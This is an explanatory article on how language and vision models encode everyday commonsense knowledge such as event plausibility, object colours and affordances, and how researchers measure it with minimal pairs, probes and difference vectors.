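# How language and vision models represent commonsense knowledge, and how researchers find out

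## What commonsense knowledge is and what it means for a network to represent it

Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge about objects, events and people that most adults share and seldom state, such as that ice cools a drink, that a toy behind a cushion still exists, and that a mug is more like a cup than like a dog. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, pick up a good deal of this knowledge from text, photographs and video, although nobody enters it as a list of facts. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, vision models learn from images or video, and vision-language models learn from images paired with text. Because a network stores what it learns only as numbers, researchers have to run experiments to find out which everyday facts it has picked up, in what form it holds them, and whether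 they affect its output.

### The main kinds

Much of commonsense knowledge concerns what objects are like and what people do with them. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) uses the word *property* for a static characteristic, such as an apple's being edible, and *affordance* for an action that people take with an object, such as wearing, lacing up or kicking off boots. People infer one from the other without noticing. For example, they infer that an object runs on electricity if someone plugged it in, and that it was rigid if it shattered. These inferences hold in typical cases but have exceptions, as do generalizations about properties (most plants don't move, but the Venus flytrap does).

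Commonsense knowledge includes how objects fall, roll and block one another, and that they still exist when out of sight. It also includes how plausible events are. Cooling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and "with yesterday" inconceivable, because the words describe no event at all. Researchers call these four grades *modal categories*. People also know how categories nest, so they expect whatever is true of animals in general to be true of dogs and of spaniels. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues, 2021) divides commonsense knowledge more finely, sorting the relations in 20 databases and other sources into 13 groups, which include time, people's goals and vocabulary.

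### Where commonsense ends and the encyclopaedia begins

Encyclopaedias also contain general facts, and the border between commonsense and encyclopaedic knowledge is vague. In *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata*, Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe (2020) extracted the commonsense part of Wikidata, the structured counterpart of Wikipedia, by keeping statements about concepts and dropping those about named things, obscure concepts or specialist fields. This rule keeps the statement that houses have rooms but excludes the statements that the Palace of Versailles has 700 rooms and that cell membranes contain cholesterol. Of the statements they kept, 68.8% only placed one thing under a broader category. Just 159 gave the usual location of an ordinary thing, which suggests that an encyclopaedia records little of everyday life.

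In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) define commonsense as knowledge that comes from a person's own experience and rests on mutual belief. They contrast it with "referenced" knowledge, which comes from books, laws and schooling. Their annotators sorted 100 questions from each of two widely used commonsense tests, and judged that 27% of those from CommonsenseQA and 56% of those from its successor required referenced knowledge. One question in the successor was about the relative size of electrons and mesons. Three of the four language models they tested, all from around 2023, scored roughly 4 to 7 percentage points lower on the commonsense questions than on the others. A good score on such a test may therefore partly reflect knowledge of textbook facts.

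The claim that most adults share this knowledge also needs qualifying, because agreement depends on the kind of statement. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the answers of 2,046 people, each of whom had judged 50 statements from a pool of 4,407. The pool mixed aphorisms with plain descriptions, and people agreed far more often on simple, literal statements. For example, 89% of those who saw the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic agreed with it, but only 12 of 21 agreed with the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Disagreement is therefore a serious problem for sayings about life, but less so for simple facts such as those about ice and drinks.

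### Why it is hard to study

Commonsense questions tend to have many right answers, whereas a question about an encyclopaedic fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, usually has one. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to correct commonsense judgements inside a network, gives the example of an apple, which may be green, red or yellow but not transparent. Similarly, a model can correctly complete "People eat" with "rice", "bread" or "meat", so checking its most likely completion against an answer key reveals little. The study instead has the model label whole statements as true or false.

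Commonsense knowledge is also a matter of degree. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, and converted each object's ratings into shares that add up to one. Yellow's share for lemons was 73%. Workers gave an object 6.2 colours on average, so a fair test has to compare a model's full distribution over colours with the workers' distribution. Context also changes how likely a conclusion seems. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, describes a drawing in which one monster runs after another down a tunnel. Viewers assume the pursuer is hostile, but they would drop that conclusion if they learned that the two were practising a dance.

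A further difficulty lies in the training data. People rarely write down what everyone knows, and in 2013 Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the habit of treating the frequency of a thing in text as its frequency in the world. The mismatch goes by the name of *reporting bias*. The words "people murder" occur together more often than "people breathe", as Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) recall in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, an example that *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats from Gordon and Van Durme. Paik and colleagues measured the effect for colour. They estimated the probability that an object *o* has colour *c* from counts of adjacent words in books:

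P(*c* | *o*) = count(*c o*) / sum of count(*c′ o*) over all 11 colours *c′*

"Green banana" was 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars. For the one-colour objects, the most frequent colour in the books matched people's first choice only 43.9% of the time.

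Early language models inherited the distortion. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, gave green as the colour of most bananas. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) ran the colour test on much larger models. Given five worked examples, the biggest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM got 82.3% and 80.8% of the one-colour objects right, and their answers matched human ratings more closely than they matched word counts. This is good evidence that increasing a model's size can overcome this form of the bias, but it doesn't show how. The counts cover only neighbouring words, and the models may well have learned what colour bananas are from longer passages.

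Kamath and colleagues found that larger models and larger datasets still fell far short of humans on spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events. Many vision-language models learn from captions, which often leave this information out. Someone who photographs two pets writes "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. They estimate that about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a vast set of web images, actually describe a spatial relation, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. A model did improve when it was trained on captions by annotators who had been told to include the missing information. Kamath and colleagues explain that colour is easier to learn because it looks similar when combined with different concepts, so black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, while "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

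Unusual events make news, so text overrepresents them. This reporting bias blurs the difference between likely and unlikely events. Impossible events hardly appear in text, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives this as the reason models correctly assign them low probabilities. A model trained only on text may therefore distinguish possible from impossible events better than likely from unlikely ones.

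### Writing the obvious down

For decades the usual remedy was to write the missing facts down by hand. In the Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat described in 1995, experts entered statements such as "You have to be awake to eat", which would confuse or insult a listener if said aloud. ConceptNet, built largely from contributions by volunteers on the web, is a *knowledge graph*, a database of concepts joined by labelled relations, with entries such as "food – capable of – go rotten". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported in *CommonsenseVIS* that it had over 3.4 million entries and 36 types of relation. It still has obvious gaps. For example, it listed a garage as a place for a barbecue but not a park. Choi, whose own research combines such graphs with language models, holds that hand-written logical rules proved too narrow and too brittle to cover ordinary life. People can inspect these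 databases directly, for example by looking up the entry for ice, whereas a neural network has no such entry.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models, and many vision models, are *transformers*. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and images into small square *patches*. It turns each token or patch into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. The list for one token or patch at one layer is called a *hidden state*.

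A layer does two things. *Attention* moves information between positions. In the sentence "She cooled her drink with fire", attention lets the hidden state at "fire" take in the fact that the sentence is about cooling a drink. A feed-forward block, or *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the hidden state at each position separately. Each part adds its result to what was already there, so that roughly

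new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, a language model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A *vision encoder*, the part of a model that handles images or video, processes patches in much the same way, and many vision-language models then feed its hidden states into a language model alongside those for the text. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs compute. After training, the model uses the same weights to compute new hidden states for each input.

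### Forms a representation could take

A *representation* is a pattern in hidden states or weights that carries information about something, whether or not the network uses it. For example, a model's hidden states might differ according to whether an event is possible. In the simplest case, a single neuron, which is one number inside an MLP, would be high for possible events and low for impossible ones. Some researchers have traced particular facts to particular neurons.

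The information could also lie along a *direction*. A hidden state **h** of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector **v** in that space. Multiplying **h** and **v** entry by entry and adding the products gives a single score, **h** · **v**. This score might be high for the ice sentence and low for the fire sentence even though no single entry of **h** differs much between them. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports such directions separating modal categories in various language models.

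A single score can rank events by plausibility, but it cannot capture all the ways in which mugs, cups, dogs and hammers resemble one another. Representing those similarities takes a pattern in many dimensions, with the distances between hidden states reflecting how alike the objects are. A network might have the simpler kind of representation without the richer one. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that a model could pair every object with its correct colour and still have nothing that corresponds to the order of colours on the spectrum.

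Knowledge may also be spread across many weights. The hidden states need not contain anything about ice and cooling until the network reads the word "ice" and several MLPs together compute it. This is compatible with the other forms, since the network uses its weights to compute every hidden state. But it affects where an experimenter should look. Searching the hidden states reveals what the network has computed for a given input, while changing the weights alters what it will compute for later inputs.

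### Present, used, and organised as in people

When people say that a network "represents" or "understands" an everyday fact, they conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that its hidden states contain the information, that it uses the information to produce its output, and that it organises the information as people do, with the same groupings and gradations.

To find out whether information is present, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression model that reads a property from hidden states. They might collect hidden states for several hundred sentences about possible and impossible events, train the probe on most of them, and test whether it classifies the rest correctly, including the ice and fire sentences. Paik and colleagues used probes on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and so cannot fill in a missing word. A probe can give misleading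 results because it is itself trained. It may pick up a correlated property, such as how rarely "fire" appears next to "drink", or learn to compute the answer from more basic information in the hidden states. Paik and colleagues therefore also measured how much training their probes needed, because information in a usable form should take little training to read out.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Testing that requires an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing hidden states or weights and observing how the output changes. One kind of intervention, *ablation*, removes something from the network. For example, if **v** has length one, replacing **h** with **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v** removes everything in **h** along that direction. A model that relied on that direction should then get worse at telling the fire sentence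 from the ice sentence. Another kind, *activation patching*, copies hidden states from one run into another. The experimenter saves a hidden state while the model processes the ice sentence, inserts it at the same place while the model processes the fire sentence, and checks whether the model now treats the event as possible. Gupta and colleagues used a version in which both runs have the same sentence, but the second has random noise added to some words. They then checked which restored hidden state brought back the right answer.

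*Steering* adds a direction to the hidden states to change the output in a particular way. If adding a multiple of **v** makes the model answer that fire would cool the drink, then the output responds to that direction. This is limited evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because a large enough change can produce hidden states that no ordinary sentence would, and the direction might affect the output only in those states.

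Probes and interventions do not establish whether a network organises this knowledge as people do. A network could separate possible from impossible events perfectly, and rely on that distinction, yet grade the cases in between quite differently from people. Testing this requires human judgements. If people rate snow as less likely than ice and more likely than fire, the scores along **v** should fall in that order. Similarly, hidden states for mugs should be closer to those for cups than to those for dogs. *Is This Just Fantasy?* reports that scores along its directions can model fine-grained differences in how people categorise events. People do not agree perfectly with one another, however, which limits how closely a network's scores can match theirs. When Nguyen and colleagues scored statements by how widely people agreed on them, the reliability of the human scores was a correlation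 of only 0.60.

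## Testing what a language model knows before looking inside

To find where a model represents the difference between possible and impossible events, a researcher first needs sentences describing both kinds of event and a measure of how well the model's output separates them. Behavioural tests provide the sentences and the score. The researcher can then collect hidden states from the same sentences and use the score as the baseline that any reading of those states has to beat. Flaws in the sentences, such as a rare word in every impossible one, carry over to the hidden-state analysis.

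### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Researchers can test whether a language model knows which of two events is more plausible by asking it or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences describing them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on several tasks, one of which used 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The probability method compares the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". The prompting versions first ask the model which word is more likely to come next. Across six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, comparing probabilities generally worked as well as prompting or better. The two methods agreed less as the task moved further from plain next-word prediction.

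A question tests whether a model can both draw a distinction and report it, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't remove this problem. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that probabilities were more reliable than simple questions, both in *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, and in models trained to follow instructions. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. It found no good evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than the answers of a nearly identical model did.

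### How the scoring works

Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to successive tokens yields the probability of the whole sentence, but the product is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a sentence of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ:

log P(sentence) = log P(*t*₁) + log P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

Each term is zero or negative, and a total closer to zero means a more probable sentence. For example, a model might score "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and the same sentence ending in "fire". The numbers here are invented, and the logarithms are natural. The shared words contribute −18.00 to both totals. The model gives "ice" a probability of 0.20 and "fire" 0.0005. It gives the full stop a probability of 0.5 after "ice" and 0.4 after "fire".

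| Sentence ends in | Shared words | Last word | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | −18.00 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −20.30 |
| fire | −18.00 | −7.60 | −0.92 | −26.52 |

The totals differ by about 6.2, which makes the ice sentence roughly 500 times as probable. The model counts as correct on this pair. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing between the two sentences in each pair would give 50%.

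The score of a single sentence means little by itself, because a long sentence about ice can easily score lower than a short one about fire. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) likewise explains that models give every string some probability, which depends on its length, its message and how common its words are, as well as on whether it is grammatical. Researchers therefore usually compare the scores of a *minimal pair*, two inputs that differ in one respect. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces the systematic use of such pairs on language models to a 2018 study of grammar by Marvin and Linzen. A later collection, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs.

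Length can still distort the comparison when a model splits one of the two words into several tokens. Suppose "airfryer" becomes three tokens with log-probabilities of −8, −1 and −0.1, while "toaster" is one token at −6. "Toaster" has the higher sum (−6 against −9.1), but "airfryer" has the higher average per token (−3.0 against −6) because its later tokens are easy to predict from the first. *Is This Just Fantasy?* uses the sum over the whole sentence, while other studies average over the tokens of the ending, so the scores are not directly comparable.

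### When an impossible word fits the topic

A pair of sentences that tests plausibility has to change what happens, whereas a pair that tests grammar can keep the meaning almost constant. Changing the event may also change other properties, such as how closely the final word is related to the rest of the sentence. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) built pairs in which relatedness favours the wrong answer. They took English and Mandarin sentences from earlier experiments on human readers and classified the critical word by whether it made the event possible, whether the event was typical, and whether the word was related to its context. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" could end in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The last two make the event impossible, but "medication" is related to the context.

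Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and each Mandarin comparison used 57. The models were open base models with at most 14 billion weights, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen and Mistral. The published scores cover 25 models in Mandarin and 40 in English, although the paper's text mentions 35 for English. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best, and the English words label each type of pair.

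| Possible word | Impossible word | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95.5–100% | 77.6–98.3% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 85.8–98.1% | 65.5–89.7% |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87.1–98.7% | not tested |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 69.0–79.4% | not tested |
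| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68.4–84.5% | 46.6–69.0% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 16.8–42.6% | 22.4–50.0% |

No model beat chance in the last row, and every model scored below chance in English. Scores that low can't come from guessing, so relatedness must have consistently pulled the models towards the impossible word. Larger models did not do better. Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights had the lowest English score, and a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion had the highest. Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten sizes of the Pythia model over the course of training. The largest one's score rose from 44% to 100% on pairs like "doctor" and "stamp", but fell from 46% to 29% on pairs like "guest" and "medication".

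This is a serious problem for using sentence probability to measure plausibility. It is less clearly a fault in the models, since base models learn to predict text, and words about illness do tend to follow other words about illness. The study also covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living being can do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* classifies such sentences as inconceivable rather than impossible.

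### Four grades of possibility in people and models

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested both people and models on all four modal categories. They wrote 70 items, each with one opening and four endings, one per category. For "baking a cake inside", the endings were an oven, an airfryer, a freezer and a sigh. In the first experiment, 149 people classified the phrases as probable, improbable, impossible or "nonsense". In the second, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

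| Category | Sorted as the researchers intended | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring categories. For example, people called 36% of the improbable events probable and 24% of the impossible ones nonsense. Their likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, even though they usually sorted the two correctly. This counts against the theory that people call an event inconceivable when its likelihood falls below a very low threshold. They might instead detect that the event involves things of the wrong kind, much as a computer program rejects a request for the square root of a dog. The experiment doesn't settle this, because people might still rank such events consistently if asked to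 compare them directly.

Hu and colleagues then measured the *surprisal* (negative log-probability) of each ending in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical ones. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not reliably separate the four categories, so the models must be doing more than recalling which words occur together. The models also separated probable from improbable events, despite reporting bias. In earlier work, models had shown this distinction only weakly, perhaps because the events tested were social, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, rather than physical.

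Surprisal predicted people's likelihood ratings well overall, but it varied widely among events that people rated near zero. In OLMo, a model with published snapshots from its training, surprisal distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones earlier in training than it distinguished improbable events from impossible ones. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

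Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It put the four categories in the expected order on average, but got only 31% of pairs like "guest" and "medication" right. These results are compatible because Hu and colleagues did not design their items to set relatedness against plausibility, so the model could do well on average in their study and still fail on most pairs that do.

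### Rules for building test items

Researchers first need to control for word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues found that models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common, even after allowing for relatedness and typicality. Researchers usually control for this by using each word in both a possible and an impossible sentence. This doesn't work for inconceivable events, because no drink can be cooled with "yesterday", so Hu and colleagues counted how often each ending occurs and corrected for it statistically. Their inconceivable endings were more common than the others, which should have raised their probability, so frequency cannot explain the result.

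A test should also include impossible events with on-topic words and possible events with off-topic ones, so that a model can't score well by tracking topics alone. Reordering the words in a sentence controls for vocabulary more strictly. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by word frequency or by how related the words are. It could still pass by learning only that buyers are people, so the items need several kinds of violation. *Is This Just Fantasy?* combines sets of items that violate physical laws, biological facts (a baby born with two wings), the requirement that an actor be alive, or the requirement that a tool be a concrete thing.

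Tests also need to account for context. Hu and colleagues point out that "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing…" makes "dragon" very probable although dragons do not exist. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) found that all the models it tested chose the plausible sentence in every pair presented without context. The models differed when an earlier passage was supposed to make an odd event acceptable, and an unrealistic setting had this effect less often than an unusual main character. Pairs without context may therefore be too easy to show any difference between recent models.

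### Where the strongest models stand

The best current models do about as well as people on many text tests of commonsense. Global PIQA asks multiple-choice questions about everyday physical situations in 100 languages. LLM Stats' *Global PIQA* lists a score of 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions, including trick questions, about space, time and social situations. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, Claude Fable scored 81.9% and people scored 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview once led with 41.7%. The human score comes from only nine people, so the gap is too small to mean much.

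Researchers can still write questions that these models get wrong. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, models have often recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 similar items, in which irrelevant numbers obscure the fact that a plan is impossible. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the impossible plan in 54.8% of cases. They selected items that a strong model had failed, so the figure shows that the weakness exists but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

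Most studies of models' internals use much smaller models than these. Probes and interventions need hidden states and weights, which companies do not release for their leading models. Even probabilities can be hard to get. OpenAI withdrew access to some of them two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Small models also need less computing, and Michaelov and colleagues ran all their experiments in under two hours on graphics processors. Some families of small models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with snapshots from training. *Is This Just Fantasy?* used models with at most 13 billion weights. Findings about how such models represent commonsense knowledge may not apply to the strongest ones.

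### What a failed test leaves undecided

A model that fails a question may lack the knowledge, or may have it without showing it in the output. The car wash question is an example of the second case. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no added instructions, the model was never right. Instructions that made it state the situation and the task before answering raised its score to 85%, while details about the car and where it was parked raised it only to 30%. Since the successful instructions added no facts about car washes, the model must already have had the knowledge it needed.

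Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by retesting four models on items the models had failed. When asked only about the relevant fact, without the misleading task, the models answered correctly over 90% of the time. However, the researchers retested only cases in which the model's first response had mentioned the problem but gone along with the plan anyway. For Claude Opus 4.6, these made up 13.2% of all items, while in another 41.1% it never raised the problem. The claim that models generally have the missing knowledge is therefore well supported for the first group but untested for the second.

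Low probability scores are ambiguous in the same way. A sentence's probability depends on frequency, relatedness and style as well as plausibility, so a model might represent plausibility clearly in its hidden states even when the other influences outweigh it in the output. *Is This Just Fantasy?* gives some evidence of this. Directions in the hidden states of its larger models often separated modal categories better than sentence probabilities did, even on the pairs that set relatedness against plausibility.

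## Finding a direction that separates possible from impossible events

*Is This Just Fantasy?*, a study led by Michael Lepori of Brown University, separated modal categories using *difference vectors*, which are directions found by averaging the differences between hidden states of paired sentences. Such a direction is simple to calculate, but it is harder to show that it tracks possibility rather than a correlated property of the words, and that the model uses it.

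### Computing the direction

The researchers took their sentence pairs from the 70 items by Hu and colleagues, in which only the ending changes. One pair is "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire." The model processes the two sentences separately, and the researchers record the hidden state at the final full stop, where attention can bring in information from every earlier word. Because the full stop is the same in both sentences, any difference between the two hidden states must come from the words before it.

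If **h**⁺ is the hidden state for the possible event in a pair and **h**⁻ the one for the impossible event, then the difference vector over *n* pairs is

**v** = (1/*n*) × sum over all pairs of (**h**⁺ − **h**⁻)

The difference for a single pair reflects much that is specific to that pair, such as other ways ice differs from fire. Averaging across pairs cancels much of this and leaves what the pairs have in common. To classify a new pair, the researchers compute **h** · **v** for each sentence and label the higher-scoring one as possible.

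Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and three pairs gave the differences (2, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 0). Their average is (3, 0). A new possible event with hidden state (1.5, 4) scores 3 × 1.5 + 0 × 4 = 4.5, and an impossible one with hidden state (0.5, 6) scores 1.5, so the method ranks them correctly. The second entry has no effect because its differences average to zero. If the average had been (3, 2), the scores would have been 12.5 and 13.5, and the method would have ranked the impossible event higher. Something similar could happen if every impossible sentence in the original pairs shared an irrelevant property, such as an unusual topic.

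The four modal categories can be combined two at a time in six ways, and the researchers computed a separate vector for each combination. One vector comes from pairs like ice and snow, another from pairs like snow and fire, and another from pairs like fire and "yesterday". The best layer may differ between vectors, so they chose each one's layer by *five-fold cross-validation*. At every layer, they divided the pairs into five parts, computed the vector from four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each part as the test. They kept the most accurate layer, or the median one if several tied, and recomputed the vector there from all the pairs.

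### How a trained probe differs

The usual alternative is a *linear probe*, which also scores hidden states along a direction but learns the direction by trial and error. A common version estimates the probability that a sentence describes a possible event as

P(possible) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the threshold *b* until the estimates fit the labels. The threshold lets a probe classify a single sentence, whereas a difference vector without one can only rank two.

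A probe can use any entry of **h**, so with 4,000 entries and a few hundred sentences, it can usually fit its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. A difference vector is less able to fit random labels because it depends only on averages and the choice of layer. But it ignores how the entries vary together, so it may miss a distinction that a trained probe would find.

Either method can miss information that a network does not represent along a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that networks represent concepts along directions, notes that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. A multi-layer probe might still recover it. But a more powerful probe can also do more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network represents the information.

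### Testing the direction on other events

The study covered four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. It tested the vectors on sentences from Goulding et al. (2024), Vega-Mendoza et al. (2021) and Kauf et al. (2023), which contain different kinds of violations than the sentences used to produce the vectors.

| Sentences | Categories | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
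| Hu and colleagues (source of the vectors) | All four | Baking a cake inside a freezer, or inside a sigh |
| Goulding and colleagues | Probable, improbable, impossible | Being born with two wings |
| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues | Probable, improbable, inconceivable | A microscope funding scientific research |
| Kauf et al. | Probable, improbable, inconceivable | A laptop buying a teacher |

The researchers compared the difference vectors with three baselines: sentence probability, random directions, and *principal components*, the directions along which a model's hidden states vary most, computed here from ordinary Wikipedia text. If a principal component had worked as well, the difference vectors' success would have been weak evidence that they capture possibility in particular. They chose the best component and the best random direction with the same cross-validation, which guards against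 a direction looking good only because it was the best of many.

In the five models with at least 2 billion weights, difference vectors matched or beat probability on every comparison and did better than the other directions. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports that difference vectors were roughly 85% accurate even at separating similar categories such as improbable and impossible, where guessing would give 50%. Probability did well on the reordered sentences, such as the laptop buying the teacher, but failed systematically when the inconceivable sentence contained a related word, such as "microscope". Principal components showed the opposite pattern, and only the difference vectors did well on both kinds of sentence.

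This is good evidence that the larger models represent more about plausibility than their probabilities show. There is less of it for impossible events than for inconceivable ones, because only the sentences from Goulding and colleagues contain events the study classes as impossible. None of the three outside sources contains both kinds of event, so the vector separating them was not tested on outside data.

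The vectors gave mixed results for the six models below 2 billion weights. They were less accurate than larger models' vectors on every comparison, and less accurate than sentence probability at separating probable from inconceivable events. The inconceivable events used to make the vectors involve an abstract thing used as a tool or container, while those in the outside tests involve a lifeless thing doing what a person does. The smaller models apparently had no single direction that reliably identified both kinds. Size may not be the only reason, since four of the six are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and was trained with older data and methods.

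### The order in which distinctions appear

The researchers also measured how well each vector worked at different model sizes, at different layers, and at successive points in the training of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. The order was much the same in all three. Vectors separating inconceivable events from the rest worked first, followed by those separating probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. In a small model, or an early layer of a larger one, the vectors may therefore separate cooling a drink with "yesterday" from the other events but barely separate cooling it with snow from cooling it with fire.

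Hu and colleagues had found a similar order over training in sentence probabilities. They found no substantial change with model size, but the hidden states did change with size. *Is This Just Fantasy?* suggests that models may distinguish inconceivable events first because verbs rarely appear with the wrong kind of noun, so word patterns alone give a strong signal. This part of the study used only the sentences from Hu and colleagues, not the pairs designed to mislead.

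### Matching people's disagreements

People often disagree about borderline events, and the researchers tested whether the vectors could predict this disagreement. They scored each sentence along three vectors: probable against improbable, improbable against impossible, and impossible against inconceivable. From these scores, they predicted the share of people who had chosen each category, using logistic regression, the same kind of model as the linear probe above. They predicted the shares for each sentence with a regression fitted on all the other sentences.

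The table gives examples from one of the three sets of human judgements, in which adults said whether something was possible. The predictions use Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights.

| Someone is about to… | People answering "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
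| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers picked these examples, but the vectors also beat all the baselines across the full sets. They gave smaller errors and higher correlations with people's answers, and they better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. Having three scores, where sentence probability gives only one, doesn't fully explain this result, because principal components and random directions also gave three scores and did worse. For the two sets with yes-or-no judgements, removing any one vector made no significant difference.

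Lepori told Brown University that where people were split evenly between impossible and improbable, the models also assigned roughly 50%. But those percentages come from the regression, which was fitted to people's answers to other sentences. The result shows that the hidden states contain the information needed to predict human disagreement, but not that the language model computes any such percentage when it generates text.

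The researchers also looked for properties that might explain the scores, using people's ratings of 2,000 varied sentences among other data. Scores on the probable–improbable vector correlated mainly with how likely people thought an event was. Scores on the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easily people could picture the sentence and with whether it brought physical objects or places to mind. *Is This Just Fantasy?* suggests from this that people may separate the two categories by trying to imagine the event. But the vector may partly measure how concrete the last word is, because the inconceivable sentences used to build it end in abstract words such as "sigh", and the impossible ones end in words for physical things, such as "freezer".

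### Earlier work on objects and their uses

Researchers had looked for physical commonsense in language models well before this, mostly by asking about objects. In 2019 Forbes and colleagues tested whether models connect objects with their properties, objects with their uses, and uses with properties. They collected over 200,000 judgements, some about the names of objects and some about particular objects in photographs. They then trained classifiers on representations from four models to decide whether two items went together, and tested the classifiers on objects that were not in the training data.

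The strongest model was BERT, a transformer from 2018. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true links it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Link | Always giving the commonest answer | BERT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property, from names | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Object and property, in photographs | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
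| Object and use | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Use and property | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

BERT's pooled score for linking uses with properties is close to the expert's, but when each property is scored separately and the scores are averaged, BERT gets 0.25 and the expert gets 0.67. Pooling hides the fact that BERT tended to get a property either entirely right or entirely wrong. The human scores are rough, because the expert judged only 50 examples per task and had not seen the photographs. How often a word appeared in text did not predict how well BERT did on it. Forbes and colleagues concluded that "only new designs—not more data" would give models this ability.

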